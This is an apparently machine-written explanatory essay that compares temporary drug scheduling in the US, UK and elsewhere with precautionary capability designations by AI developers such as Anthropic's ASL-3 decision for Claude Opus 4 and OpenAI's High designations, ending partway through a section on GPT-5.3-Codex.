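# Provisional risk classification under uncertainty: temporary drug scheduling and precautionary AI capability designations

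## What it means to classify a risk provisionally

Provisional classification means placing something in a risk category, with the duties that follow, before the evidence normally required is complete. Drug agencies do this to new substances they consider too dangerous to leave on sale while scientists study them. Some AI developers now do something similar with their own models.

In June 2026 the British government banned seven orphines for a year. These synthetic opioids had begun appearing in large numbers on the country's drug market about a year earlier. According to Hansard's record of the debate on the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told MPs that orphines had played a part in at least 22 deaths. She linked three of the seven compounds to deaths in the UK. For the other four, she cited only a notice from the EU's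 drugs agency that they were on the European market. The government did not need a full account of how any of them acts in the body, and it issued the ban less than six weeks after its expert advisers reported.

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but applied them as a precaution while it continued testing.

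The two cases differ most in who made the rule and whom it binds. The orphine ban is criminal law, and anyone who supplies one of the seven compounds faces up to 14 years in prison. Temporary drug bans in the United States are also criminal law. Anthropic's designation was mostly a company's decision about its own product, under a policy the company had written. The incentives also differ. When a drug agency bans something harmless, most of the burden falls on others, whereas a developer pays for its own safeguards and earns money from releasing models. This should push agencies towards restricting too much and developers towards restricting too little, although Anthropic chose the more cautious option in 2025.

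### Drug schedules and the ordinary way into one

A drug schedule is a legal list of substances subject to the same level of control. The United States has five, under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Lower-numbered schedules have stricter controls, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. Heroin is in Schedule I and some cough syrups are in Schedule V. Congress can add a substance by passing a law. The Attorney General can also add one through an administrative process, and normally delegates that power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

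A substance belongs in Schedule I if it has a "high potential for abuse", if medicine has no accepted use for it, and if it lacks accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Congress left all of these terms undefined, as Kreit (2026) points out in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*. To decide where a substance belongs, the Attorney General must consider eight factors, which Congress set out in the U.S. Code section *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*:

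1. its potential for abuse, in itself or compared with other substances;
2. what research shows about its pharmacology, where anything is known;
3. how much scientists know about it more generally;
4. its history and current pattern of abuse;
5. how widespread, lasting and significant the abuse is;
6. the risk, if any, to public health;
7. how liable it is to cause psychological or physical dependence;
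8. whether it is an immediate precursor (a direct chemical ingredient) of a substance already under control.

Before starting proceedings, the Attorney General must gather data and ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a written scientific and medical evaluation. HHS considers factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 on this list, along with the scientific aspects of the other three, and recommends a schedule. Its scientific and medical conclusions bind the Attorney General, who may not control the substance if HHS recommends against it. Scheduling then requires formal rulemaking on the record, with an opportunity for a hearing.

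The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 208 substances on which DEA acted between 2020 and 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026). The ordinary procedure, which requires DEA to request an HHS evaluation, applied to 95 of them, fewer than half, and DEA requested the evaluation every time. Its decision matched the HHS recommendation in all 84 cases that had reached a final decision, a figure that Hasse (2026) also reports in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. The other 113 substances needed no evaluation because the statute waives it for temporary orders, for drugs that a treaty obliges the United States to control, and for immediate precursors.

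The ordinary standard is also less exact than a list of eight factors suggests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff do the evaluations for HHS, has no written definition of "potential for abuse." Its officials told GAO that they rely on professional judgment, and that the lack of a definition causes trouble when a new substance does not resemble anything already on the schedules. Those are the substances an agency might want to ban temporarily, so even a complete evaluation would leave a good deal to judgment.

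Temporary scheduling, the US power to place a substance in Schedule I for a limited time to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, skips most of the usual procedure. *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes it as expedited, with "more limited factfinding". DEA has to weigh only factors 4, 5 and 6, so it can act without evidence on pharmacology or dependence. The substance still goes straight into the strictest category, because the law doesn't allow temporary placement in any other. Schedule I is defined partly by the lack of an accepted medical use, but a temporary order can put a substance there without examining whether it has one. DEA noted this in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), an August order on three opioids related to compounds in the kratom plant, though it went on to find no evidence of an accepted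 medical use.

### Thresholds and safeguards for AI models

A frontier safety framework is a policy published by a developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

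Each area has capability thresholds, described levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, for example, that means giving a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Evaluators call this difference uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model reaches Critical when it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI has committed to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified what they are.

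Safeguards against misuse limit what users can get out of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, separate systems that screen inputs and outputs. Security controls protect the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the other protections. ASL-3 covers both misuse safeguards and security controls, and Anthropic designed it to withstand sophisticated attackers short of governments.

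Developers describe thresholds in words, and their tests only indicate when a model may have reached one, so the results can be inconclusive. Anthropic's policy applies the stricter standard both when a model has reached a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. A precautionary designation therefore treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold when nobody has established that it has. A model that no one has adequately tested gets the stricter treatment until the company finds grounds to relax it. Drug law starts from the opposite default, leaving an unstudied substance uncontrolled until a government finds grounds to act.

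### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever classifies a risk early can make two errors: restricting something harmless or leaving something dangerous unrestricted. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), a campaign group, fears the first error in the case of SR-17018, an opioid compound that DEA moved to place in Schedule I on an emergency basis in August 2026. In *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026), SSDP warned that the placement could obstruct research into the compound, which came out of publicly funded work on safer approaches to pain and opioid dependence. SSDP is a party to the dispute and its warning is a prediction, but predictions may be all that anyone can offer, since the loss would consist of studies that nobody ran. The same error is milder for AI models, at least under safeguards as narrow as ASL-3. Anthropic acknowledged that its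 classifiers may occasionally block legitimate questions and that they moderately increase the computation needed to run the model.

Xylazine, a veterinary sedative that has become an additive in street drugs, is an example of the second error. Bureaucracy Times reports that DEA asked HHS for an evaluation, that HHS took three years to return its recommendation, and that DEA had still not finished its own review by the spring of 2026. Throughout that time, xylazine kept turning up in the drug supply and was on no federal schedule. An agency that waits for evidence leaves a substance in its existing legal category, even if that category is "unscheduled", and that category has its own consequences.

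A little arithmetic makes the choice plainer. Let *p* be the probability that a substance or model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm per month if it is dangerous and stays free, and *C* the loss per month if it is harmless and someone restricts it. If the evidence will take *T* months to arrive, waiting has an expected cost of *pHT* and restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*CT*. Restricting is cheaper whenever

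*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be nine times the loss, the threshold is a probability of 10 per cent, far below proof. The threshold does not depend on *T*, so a slow investigation makes a wrong choice worse but is not by itself a reason to prefer either choice.

That holds only if evidence arrives equally fast under both choices, and often it will not. British researchers who want to work with an orphine now need a Home Office licence, and DEA's temporary orders extend Schedule I controls to research. If a ban slows the studies that would show whether it was necessary, restriction lasts longer than waiting would have, and *T* no longer cancels. Irreversible harm, however, favours restriction, because a ban can end and a seller can return to the market, but the harm cannot be undone. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it threatens would be immediate or irreversible,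 so its thresholds cover cases in which learning from a mistake comes too late. The simple formula understates the danger in these cases because it assumes a steady monthly harm.

A developer can also keep a finished model unreleased until testing is complete. A drug agency lacks this option because people are usually already taking a new drug by the time officials hear of it. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse by customers, though someone could still steal the weights. The developer forgoes the model's usefulness and the revenue from it for as long as testing lasts.

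### The parts of a provisional classification

Any provisional classification needs a trigger, the finding that allows someone to act, and a rule about the evidence for that finding. It imposes burdens on particular people. It may have an expiry date, on which it ends unless someone acts, and it needs an exit, a way to end early or become permanent. Someone must also have the authority to make these decisions.

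Small differences in wording affect which drugs a government can act against. The US trigger is an imminent hazard to public safety. Under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, a British minister can act against a drug that "is being, or is likely to be, misused" if the misuse is having harmful effects or is capable of having them, so the power covers even a drug that nobody in the country has yet taken. The Home Office has described it as a power to control substances "considered harmful or potentially harmful" for up to 12 months while the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs prepares fuller advice.

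The evidence for a provisional classification can be thin even when the standard for triggering one sounds demanding. A US order on concentrated products of 7-hydroxymitragynine, a kratom compound, is due to take effect on 9 December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026) reports that DEA cited 169 adverse-event reports from 2023 to October 2026, of which 154 were serious and 21 involved deaths. DEA did not establish that the compound alone caused every death. Such reports can support a finding of hazard without settling the pharmacological question.

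The table compares the two statutory powers with Anthropic's designation of 2025, which stands in for developers generally.

| | US temporary order | UK temporary class drug order | Developer's precautionary designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Schedule I placement is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety | Actual or likely misuse, with actual or possible harmful effects | The developer has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold |
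| **Evidence** | Three of the eight factors: pattern of abuse, its extent, risk to public health | Advice or a recommendation from the Advisory Council | The developer's own capability tests |
| **Burdens** | Schedule I controls and penalties for anyone who handles the substance, researchers included | Up to 14 years in prison for making, supplying, importing or exporting; licences for research | Stricter safeguards at the developer's expense; some blocked requests for users |
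| **Expiry** | Two years, plus up to one more during permanent proceedings | One year, or 40 days without Parliament's approval | No fixed date |
| **Exit** | Permanent rulemaking, or lapse | Permanent control, revocation, or lapse | The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and may then relax the safeguards |
| **Authority** | Attorney General, through DEA | Home Secretary, with approval by both Houses of Parliament | The company |

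At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board. In Britain, the minister who made the orphine order had to bring it before both Houses of Parliament, where an opposition spokesman supported it and asked when a permanent measure would replace it.

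## How drug agencies place a substance under temporary control

The U.S. government has had the power to schedule drugs temporarily since October 1984, according to the amendment history of section 811 in the U.S. Code. Ordinary scheduling had become too slow. As the Supreme Court described in *Touby v. United States* (1991), underground chemists slightly altered controlled drugs to make new ones that had much the same effect but fell outside the schedules, and these sold widely before the government could schedule them. Congress responded with subsection (h) of section 811, which lets the government control a drug first and complete the usual procedure afterwards.

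### The American procedure, step by step

The DEA Administrator makes the finding of imminent hazard on the Attorney General's behalf. The substance must also either be on no other schedule or have no approval or exemption in effect under the federal law on new medicines. An exemption allows researchers to test an unapproved drug on people.

The order that DEA issued in August 2026 on three relatives of 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), the kratom compound, went through these steps:

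1. On 15 December 2025 DEA notified HHS by letter that it intended to schedule the three substances temporarily.
2. On 20 January 2026 HHS replied that it had no objection. FDA had found no approved medicine containing any of them and no application to test one on people.
3. In May DEA completed its analysis of the three factors that a temporary order requires.
4. On 6 July DEA published a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and discussed its findings there.
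5. DEA waited for at least 30 days, as the statute requires.
6. On 26 August DEA published the order. It took effect the same day and runs until 26 August 2028.

Unlike in ordinary scheduling, HHS cannot veto a temporary order. DEA only has to notify HHS by letter and consider its comments. In this case, HHS's reply mostly addressed whether anyone was developing the substances as medicines.

Under an older text of DEA's regulation, *21 C.F.R. § 1308.49 Emergency scheduling*, the agency must wait 30 days from both the published notice and the notification to HHS. The 2025 text at FindLaw specifies calendar days. Since DEA had notified HHS months earlier, the July notice determined the earliest date for the order, 5 August.

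This was slow for an emergency procedure. More than eight months passed between the letter to HHS and the order, including more than five between HHS's reply and the published notice. The statute accounts for only 30 days of the delay, and the agencies, mainly DEA, controlled the rest. At least two of the three substances were already on the consumer market.

DEA had found no consumer sales of the third substance, MGM-16. According to Drug Policy Facts' *DEA Announces Its Intent to Place 7-OH and Three Related Substances*, the agency had found one vendor's site listing it for future sale. DEA reasoned that banning only the closely related MGM-15 would leave a loophole that manufacturers were ready to use. An "imminent hazard" can therefore include a product that nobody is known to have bought. This makes the American trigger closer to the British one, which includes the phrase "likely to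 be misused", than the wording of the two statutes suggests.

Temporary scheduling is legally done by order rather than by rule, which affects how much say the public has. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it. When DEA extended a temporary order in December 2025, it argued that this duty didn't apply because Congress had told the Attorney General to schedule drugs permanently by rule but temporarily by order. It added that even if the duty did apply, the urgency would be good cause to skip it. People can still write to the agency. SSDP made a formal administrative request about the opioid SR-17018, but DEA went ahead with its order on 27 August 2026.

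The notice period gives sellers and researchers a warning. The Justice Department pointed out that its December order on 7-OH left at least 30 days to remove affected products from supply chains and apply for registration, EconoTimes reports. Sellers can also use that month to clear their stock. Once the order takes effect, companies and laboratories already registered with DEA get another 30 days to meet the requirements on labels, inventories and records.

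### A notice that DEA had to write twice

7-OH was harder to ban than its relatives because kratom leaves contain a little of it. DEA (2026) announced on 1 July that it would schedule 7-OH only above a threshold. It also said HHS had confirmed that synthetic 7-OH and the three relatives had no accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse. The drug policy magazine Filter reported a proposed limit of 0.05 per cent by dry weight for kratom plant material and expected the 7-OH order in the first week of August. Instead, DEA issued an order that covered only the three relatives and set no threshold.

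On 9 October the Justice Department announced new notices on all four substances. *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026) reports that HHS had revised its advice. Control would now apply above 1 milligram per gram in solids, twice the July limit for plant material, or 1 milligram per millilitre in liquids. It would also cover any product in which the ratio of mitragynine, kratom's main alkaloid, to 7-OH is below 100 to 1. HHS wanted to distinguish deliberately concentrated products from those with roughly the plant's composition.

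HHS had also found evidence that one of the three relatives, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, might occur in traces in some kratom products, though it called the science "still evolving". DEA had already banned that compound at any concentration, and a trade group, the American Kratom Association, had sued in August to keep the ban from applying to ordinary kratom. The August controls stayed in force during a second DEA notice period. The new order, due to take effect on 9 December, applies the same threshold to the compound as to 7-OH. CT Mirror's *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the result as a ban that spares products made from the plant.

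DEA narrowed one of its temporary bans after about fifteen weeks. If it made a mistake, it was about the scope of the ban, not the danger of the drug. The three-factor analysis covers abuse and harm, so DEA could easily have missed a question about what kratom leaves contain. With a formal comment period before the first order, it might have learned the answer sooner, but potent opioids would also have stayed in shops for longer. American poison centres recorded 901 reports of exposure to 7-OH in the first half of 2026, compared with 593 in all of 2025.

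### MDMB-4en-PINACA, from treaty vote to permanent rule

MDMB-4en-PINACA is a synthetic cannabinoid, a laboratory-made drug that acts on the same receptors in the brain as cannabis. It can cause psychosis, seizures and death. DEA placed it under temporary control on 12 December 2023 and has since made the control permanent. The dates below come mostly from DEA's April 2026 final rule.

| Date | Step |
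|---|---|
| 14 April 2021 | The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes to control the drug under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances |
| 19 November 2021 | DEA asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation |
| 29 September 2023 | HHS sends the evaluation and recommends Schedule I |
| 12 December 2023 | DEA schedules the drug temporarily, with five other synthetic cannabinoids |
| 2 October 2025 | DEA proposes permanent control |
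| 12 December 2025 | The temporary order expires, and DEA extends it for up to a year |
| April 2026 | DEA issues the final rule |

The pre-publication copy of the final rule gives a planned publication date of 24 April, while a later copy of the text from DEA (2026) gives an effective date of 27 April.

When DEA used its emergency power, it had already held the full HHS evaluation, which recommended Schedule I, for more than ten weeks. Temporary scheduling is usually justified on the grounds that the science will take too long, but here only DEA's own analysis and the formal rulemaking remained. DEA took almost 22 months to publish the proposal. Provisional control can therefore compensate for an agency's backlog as well as for missing evidence, and an outsider who sees only the word "temporary" can't tell which it is.

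The delay before the temporary order is harder to explain. The 1971 Convention obliged the United States to control the drug after the UN vote, and the Controlled Substances Act provides a separate temporary order for meeting treaty obligations. That order depends on consultation between HHS and the Attorney General, which did not happen in this case. About 32 months passed between the UN vote and the first federal order that named the drug.

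DEA received 50 comments on its proposal to schedule the drug permanently. Of these, 37 supported the rule, and nobody asked for a hearing. Seven commenters worried that Schedule I would hinder research, though five of them agreed with DEA about the drug's harm. DEA replied that researchers can register to work with Schedule I substances. Another commenter wrote that very little research had been done to confirm the drug's harmful effects. DEA responded by citing studies of how the drug binds to receptors, animal experiments and reports of fatal poisonings.

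An advocacy group objected to DEA's plan to make the permanent rule take effect at once, without the usual 30-day delay. The group argued that the end of a temporary order is foreseeable and that an agency with "ample time to plan" can't treat the deadline as an emergency. DEA held that a delay would be unnecessary and against the public interest. DEA may be right about the delay, since nothing would change for people already subject to the temporary controls, but the group's complaint about planning seems fair.

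The other five cannabinoids from the 2023 order also kept their temporary status beyond the first two years. The DEA made control permanent for four of them in a final rule of 1 May 2026: 4F-MDMB-BUTICA, ADB-4en-PINACA, 5F-EDMB-PICA and MMB-FUBICA. A DEA order of December 2025 extended temporary control of the fifth, CUMYL-PEGACLONE, to 12 December 2026, and a separate DEA document of 13 May 2026 dealt with its permanent placement.

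### Britain's order on orphines

In Britain, the Home Secretary can make a temporary class drug order under section 2A of the Misuse of Drugs Act on a recommendation from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), subject to Parliament's later approval. The council assesses whether there is actual or likely misuse and actual or possible harm, and the minister then considers the same two questions. Jones (2026) wrote in a letter of 18 May 2026, *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines*, that she was satisfied on both.

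The council had reported on 30 April. ACMD (2026) cited more than 15 confirmed deaths involving orphines in England since the spring of 2025. A programme that collects coroners' findings in England and Wales had 14 detections of orphines, 11 of them of the compound cychlorphine. The council could not rule out that some of these were the same deaths, so the two figures can't be added. The council also cited 206 reports of orphines in drug samples sent to the UN from several countries since 2024, and 60 post-mortem cases from the United States.

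The deaths were becoming more frequent. *Circular 002/2026* (2026), the government's guidance for police on the order, records twelve deaths between September and December 2025, five of them in December. By July, ministers were citing at least 22 UK deaths, 14 of which occurred between December and March, according to Hansard. These counts don't show how many of the people would have lived without the orphine, because a drug user's blood often contains several drugs. Still, a rise within a year in deaths involving a new group of drugs is one of the clearest warnings a drug market provides.

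The council had less evidence on the drugs themselves. It described published information on orphines as limited and relied on laboratory binding studies and some old animal tests, many of them connected with a 1960s search for painkillers. It also asked the medicines regulator about legitimate uses. The regulator had no record of clinical trials, unlicensed imports or pending licence applications for the compounds. FDA had checked roughly the same things for the kratom relatives.

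The council preferred permanent control in Class A, the category with the heaviest penalties, for seven named compounds and for two generic definitions that would cover many of their chemical relatives. It proposed a temporary order as a fallback in case Parliament could not move fast enough, and limited that order to the seven named compounds because the evidence of immediate risk was strongest for them.

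Jones accepted all of this, but permanent control needs a debate and a vote in each House and then an order from the Privy Council, a body that formally makes some kinds of British law. She expected that to take months. As with MDMB-4en-PINACA, the government had a final expert recommendation but too little time to complete the procedure. But the British experts based theirs on much less pharmacological evidence, so the permanent classification will also rest partly on inference unless new research appears first.

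The government laid the temporary order before Parliament on 10 June, and it came into force at 00:01 on 11 June, six weeks after the council's report. There was no notice period comparable to the American one. The order could take effect this quickly because the government used what Parliament calls the made affirmative procedure, under which an order applies at once but lapses unless both Houses approve it in time.

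Parliament has 40 days from the making of the order to approve it. The count includes non-sitting days, so the deadline for the orphines order was Friday 17 July, 37 days after the government laid it. The count does stop when both Houses rise, according to UK Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026 Reading list* (2026). A Commons committee held the first debate on the order on 7 July, when the ban had been law for almost four weeks, and the Commons approved it on 13 July. A Lords committee considered it on 14 July, according to Hansard, and it came before the Lords again on 15 July.

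Before June, the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 already restricted orphines as potent psychoactive substances, so the temporary order mainly raised the penalties for making, importing and selling them. As a side effect, the order made it legal for a prisoner to possess an orphine, at least under the 2016 act and the Misuse of Drugs Act. The 2016 act makes it an offence to possess psychoactive substances in prison, but it excludes any drug that the Misuse of Drugs Act regulates, and a temporary order under that act does not make simple possession an offence.

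The council had anticipated this. In 2019 it had concluded that a possession offence made little difference to the use of new drugs in prisons, but it now pointed out that it had reached that conclusion before synthetic opioids became more available, and it no longer knew whether the conclusion held. Full Class A control will restore an offence of possession, both in prison and outside it. Jones could not tell MPs when full control would begin, but she promised to act well within the order's one-year term.

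American officials also moved to control these drugs, publishing a notice on cychlorphine and three other orphines on 1 July. They planned to issue the order on 31 July but issued it on 27 August, eleven weeks after the British ban took effect. This comparison slightly favours Britain, because the council's review came before its six weeks began. China went further than either country and put the entire class of orphine-related substances under control from 1 October, according to People's Daily Online's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026).

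### New Zealand, Canada and the UN conventions

Canada's health minister can impose temporary control without a vote in Parliament. Section 60.1 of the Controlled Drugs and Substances Act, in force since 2017, lets the minister add a substance to the act's Schedule V for up to a year on reasonable grounds to believe that it poses a significant risk to public health or safety. If people are importing or distributing the substance for no legitimate purpose, the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it *may* pose a risk. Neither the American nor the British test explicitly lowers the threshold in this way. Schedule V has no offence of simple possession, so Canada's order, like Britain's, is aimed at suppliers, while an American order also covers possession.

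New Zealand has changed its approach twice. From 2011 its minister could ban a substance for a year by a notice in the official gazette if it posed, or might pose, a risk of harm. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 replaced these notices with a general rule that nobody may sell a new psychoactive product until its maker has shown that it carries no more than a low risk. This reverses the usual default in drug law and is much closer to how Anthropic treats a model it has not adequately tested. In 2019 Parliament brought back a temporary power alongside that rule.

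The UN drug conventions also have provisional measures, but these bind governments, not the people who handle drugs. Under article 3 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require countries to apply the convention's Schedule I controls to a substance while the World Health Organization reviews it. The measure has no fixed end date and lasts until the commission decides on the substance. The 1971 Convention is weaker because it obliges governments only to examine whether to apply controls provisionally. For MDMB-4en-PINACA, this would have left the choice to each country until the 2021 vote.

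### Which substances came under temporary control in 2025 and 2026

Most of the US temporary scheduling covered here took place in 2026. In late 2025, DEA only extended the temporary scheduling of the six cannabinoids. It added bromazolam, a sedative from the same family as Valium, by an order of 16 March 2026, and 2-fluorodeschloroketamine, a relative of the anaesthetic ketamine, by an order of 22 May. On 24 June, DEA announced that it planned to add O-desmethyltramadol, which the body produces from the painkiller tramadol, on or after 24 July.

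| Substance | Country | Start of temporary control | End date set at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synthetic cannabinoids | US | 12 December 2023, extended in December 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| Bromazolam | US | 16 March 2026 | 16 March 2028 |
| 2-fluorodeschloroketamine | US | 22 May 2026 | 22 May 2028 |
| Seven orphines | UK | 11 June 2026 | One year after the start |
| Mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15 and MGM-16 | US | 26 August 2026 | 26 August 2028 |
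| Four orphines | US | 27 August 2026 | Two years after the start |
| 7-OH and mitragynine pseudoindoxyl above a threshold | US | Due on 9 December 2026 | 9 December 2028 |

The orphines order was Britain's first of its kind in ten years, while DEA issued several in 2026 alone. Differences in existing law probably explain this gap more than differences in caution do. Since 2016 Britain has had a general ban on supplying psychoactive substances, so a new drug is usually under some control as soon as it appears, and a temporary order only makes that control stricter. The United States has a law against analogues of scheduled drugs but no equally broad ban, so DEA has more reason to temporarily schedule each new substance by name.

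## How AI developers designate a model as a precaution

An AI developer can designate a model as a precaution on less evidence than a drug agency needs to ban a substance temporarily. The agency must first make a finding of hazard or misuse. Under rules they wrote themselves, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each put stronger safeguards on a model because they could not rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold.

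### What the frameworks require

Anthropic had the most explicit rule in 2025. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May required the company to move a model from the baseline safeguards, ASL-2, to ASL-3 if it could not show that the model was "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. Anthropic would then test the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4, the next level.

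To show that a model was far enough below, Anthropic had to do four things:

1. make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most consequential ways of misusing the model;
2. run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
3. demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from the model, even from a version without safety training;
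4. forecast, informally, how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. Anthropic expected that it sometimes would not be. In a footnote, the company anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

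Anthropic required the full assessment only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. A model qualified if it performed as well on risk-related tests as would be expected from training with at least four times the earlier model's computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. A smaller upgrade needed no further testing, so in practice it could keep the existing safeguards without a new justification. Because each model was compared with the last fully assessed one, a series of small upgrades would eventually trigger a full assessment.

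Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and sets an alert threshold for each, which a model should reach first. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), reaching an alert threshold should indicate that a model may reach the CCL before its next full assessment. Google then assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, but if the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may respond by changing the alert threshold.

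Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that when the company can't rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it gives the model a separate designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and applies safeguards accordingly. In making this judgement, the company includes a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and its understanding of the threats. The April 2026 framework added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe.

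OpenAI's commitment to have adequate safeguards before release covers models that have reached High capability. OpenAI has described its stricter treatment of models that only might have reached that level as a case-by-case decision. In July 2025, for example, it wrote that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

Whether a company has promised to take a precaution matters most when the precaution is commercially inconvenient. If it has promised to treat doubtful models as dangerous and doesn't, outsiders can cite the commitment it broke. Without such a promise, it can abandon its past caution without breaking its word. In practice the gap has narrowed, because since February 2026 OpenAI has justified its designations in nearly the same words as Google, saying that it cannot rule out the higher level.

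### Claude Opus 4 and the model left at the lower level

Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the relevant threshold to stay under ASL-2. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks used as stand-ins for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards working before they became compulsory and expected the first version to have faults that only practice would reveal.

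A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Neither finding established that the model could give the level of help that the threshold describes. Anthropic noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the higher level, but had not determined whether the model crossed the CBRN threshold.

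Anthropic described the decision in two ways that don't quite match. In its announcement, it said its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests a voluntary step. In the longer report, it said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which would have made ASL-3 compulsory under the policy. Both may be true, since the company committed itself early and then got ambiguous results. But the case is weak evidence that the rule can constrain Anthropic, because nobody knows what the company would have done with the same results if the safeguards had not been ready.

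Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a companion model to Claude Opus 4, under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had also improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic judged its gains more modest and not close to the ASL-3 thresholds. Opus 4 had done substantially better on CBRN tests and was better at using tools and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic thus classified two closely related models separately, based on each one's results. It could test both models and decide for itself what to sell, whereas DEA had to anticipate what manufacturers would do next, so it banned the kratom relative MGM-16 along with its near twin.

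Anthropic kept the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but its policy set no deadline for deciding. The policy required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. That review covered whether the safeguards were suitable and well implemented, so Anthropic could re-approve them indefinitely without deciding whether the model needed them.

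### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High capability threshold in biology. It considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already put early versions of these safeguards on models below that threshold, including o3, and had used the experience to fix problems in the software and in its human reviewers' work.

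Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, classified the system as High in the biological and chemical domain. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this.

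OpenAI's reason was that its previous models had already been on the verge of High, and the new system was a little better. It wrote that each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but together they could carry a model over the threshold.

This argument addresses a weakness in testing each model against the one before. If every model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, no single comparison will identify the one that crossed the threshold, and a developer could end up well above it without noticing. But the same argument makes the designation hard to end. Any later model that is at least as capable will inherit it, and the developer has little reason to go back and check whether the first one warranted it. In February 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High in biology, more than six months after the first designation, and had not announced that the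 evidence for the first model had become definitive.

The designation was also broader than the testing behind it. OpenAI prioritized biological tests because it considered biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it used the results for the whole biological and chemical category. In cybersecurity, it found the same system comparable to o3 and left it below High. A single product can therefore be provisionally classified for one danger and under the ordinary rules for another, whereas a drug's placement in Schedule I applies to everyone and every purpose.

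### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that can only exclude

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI defines a model as High in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws.

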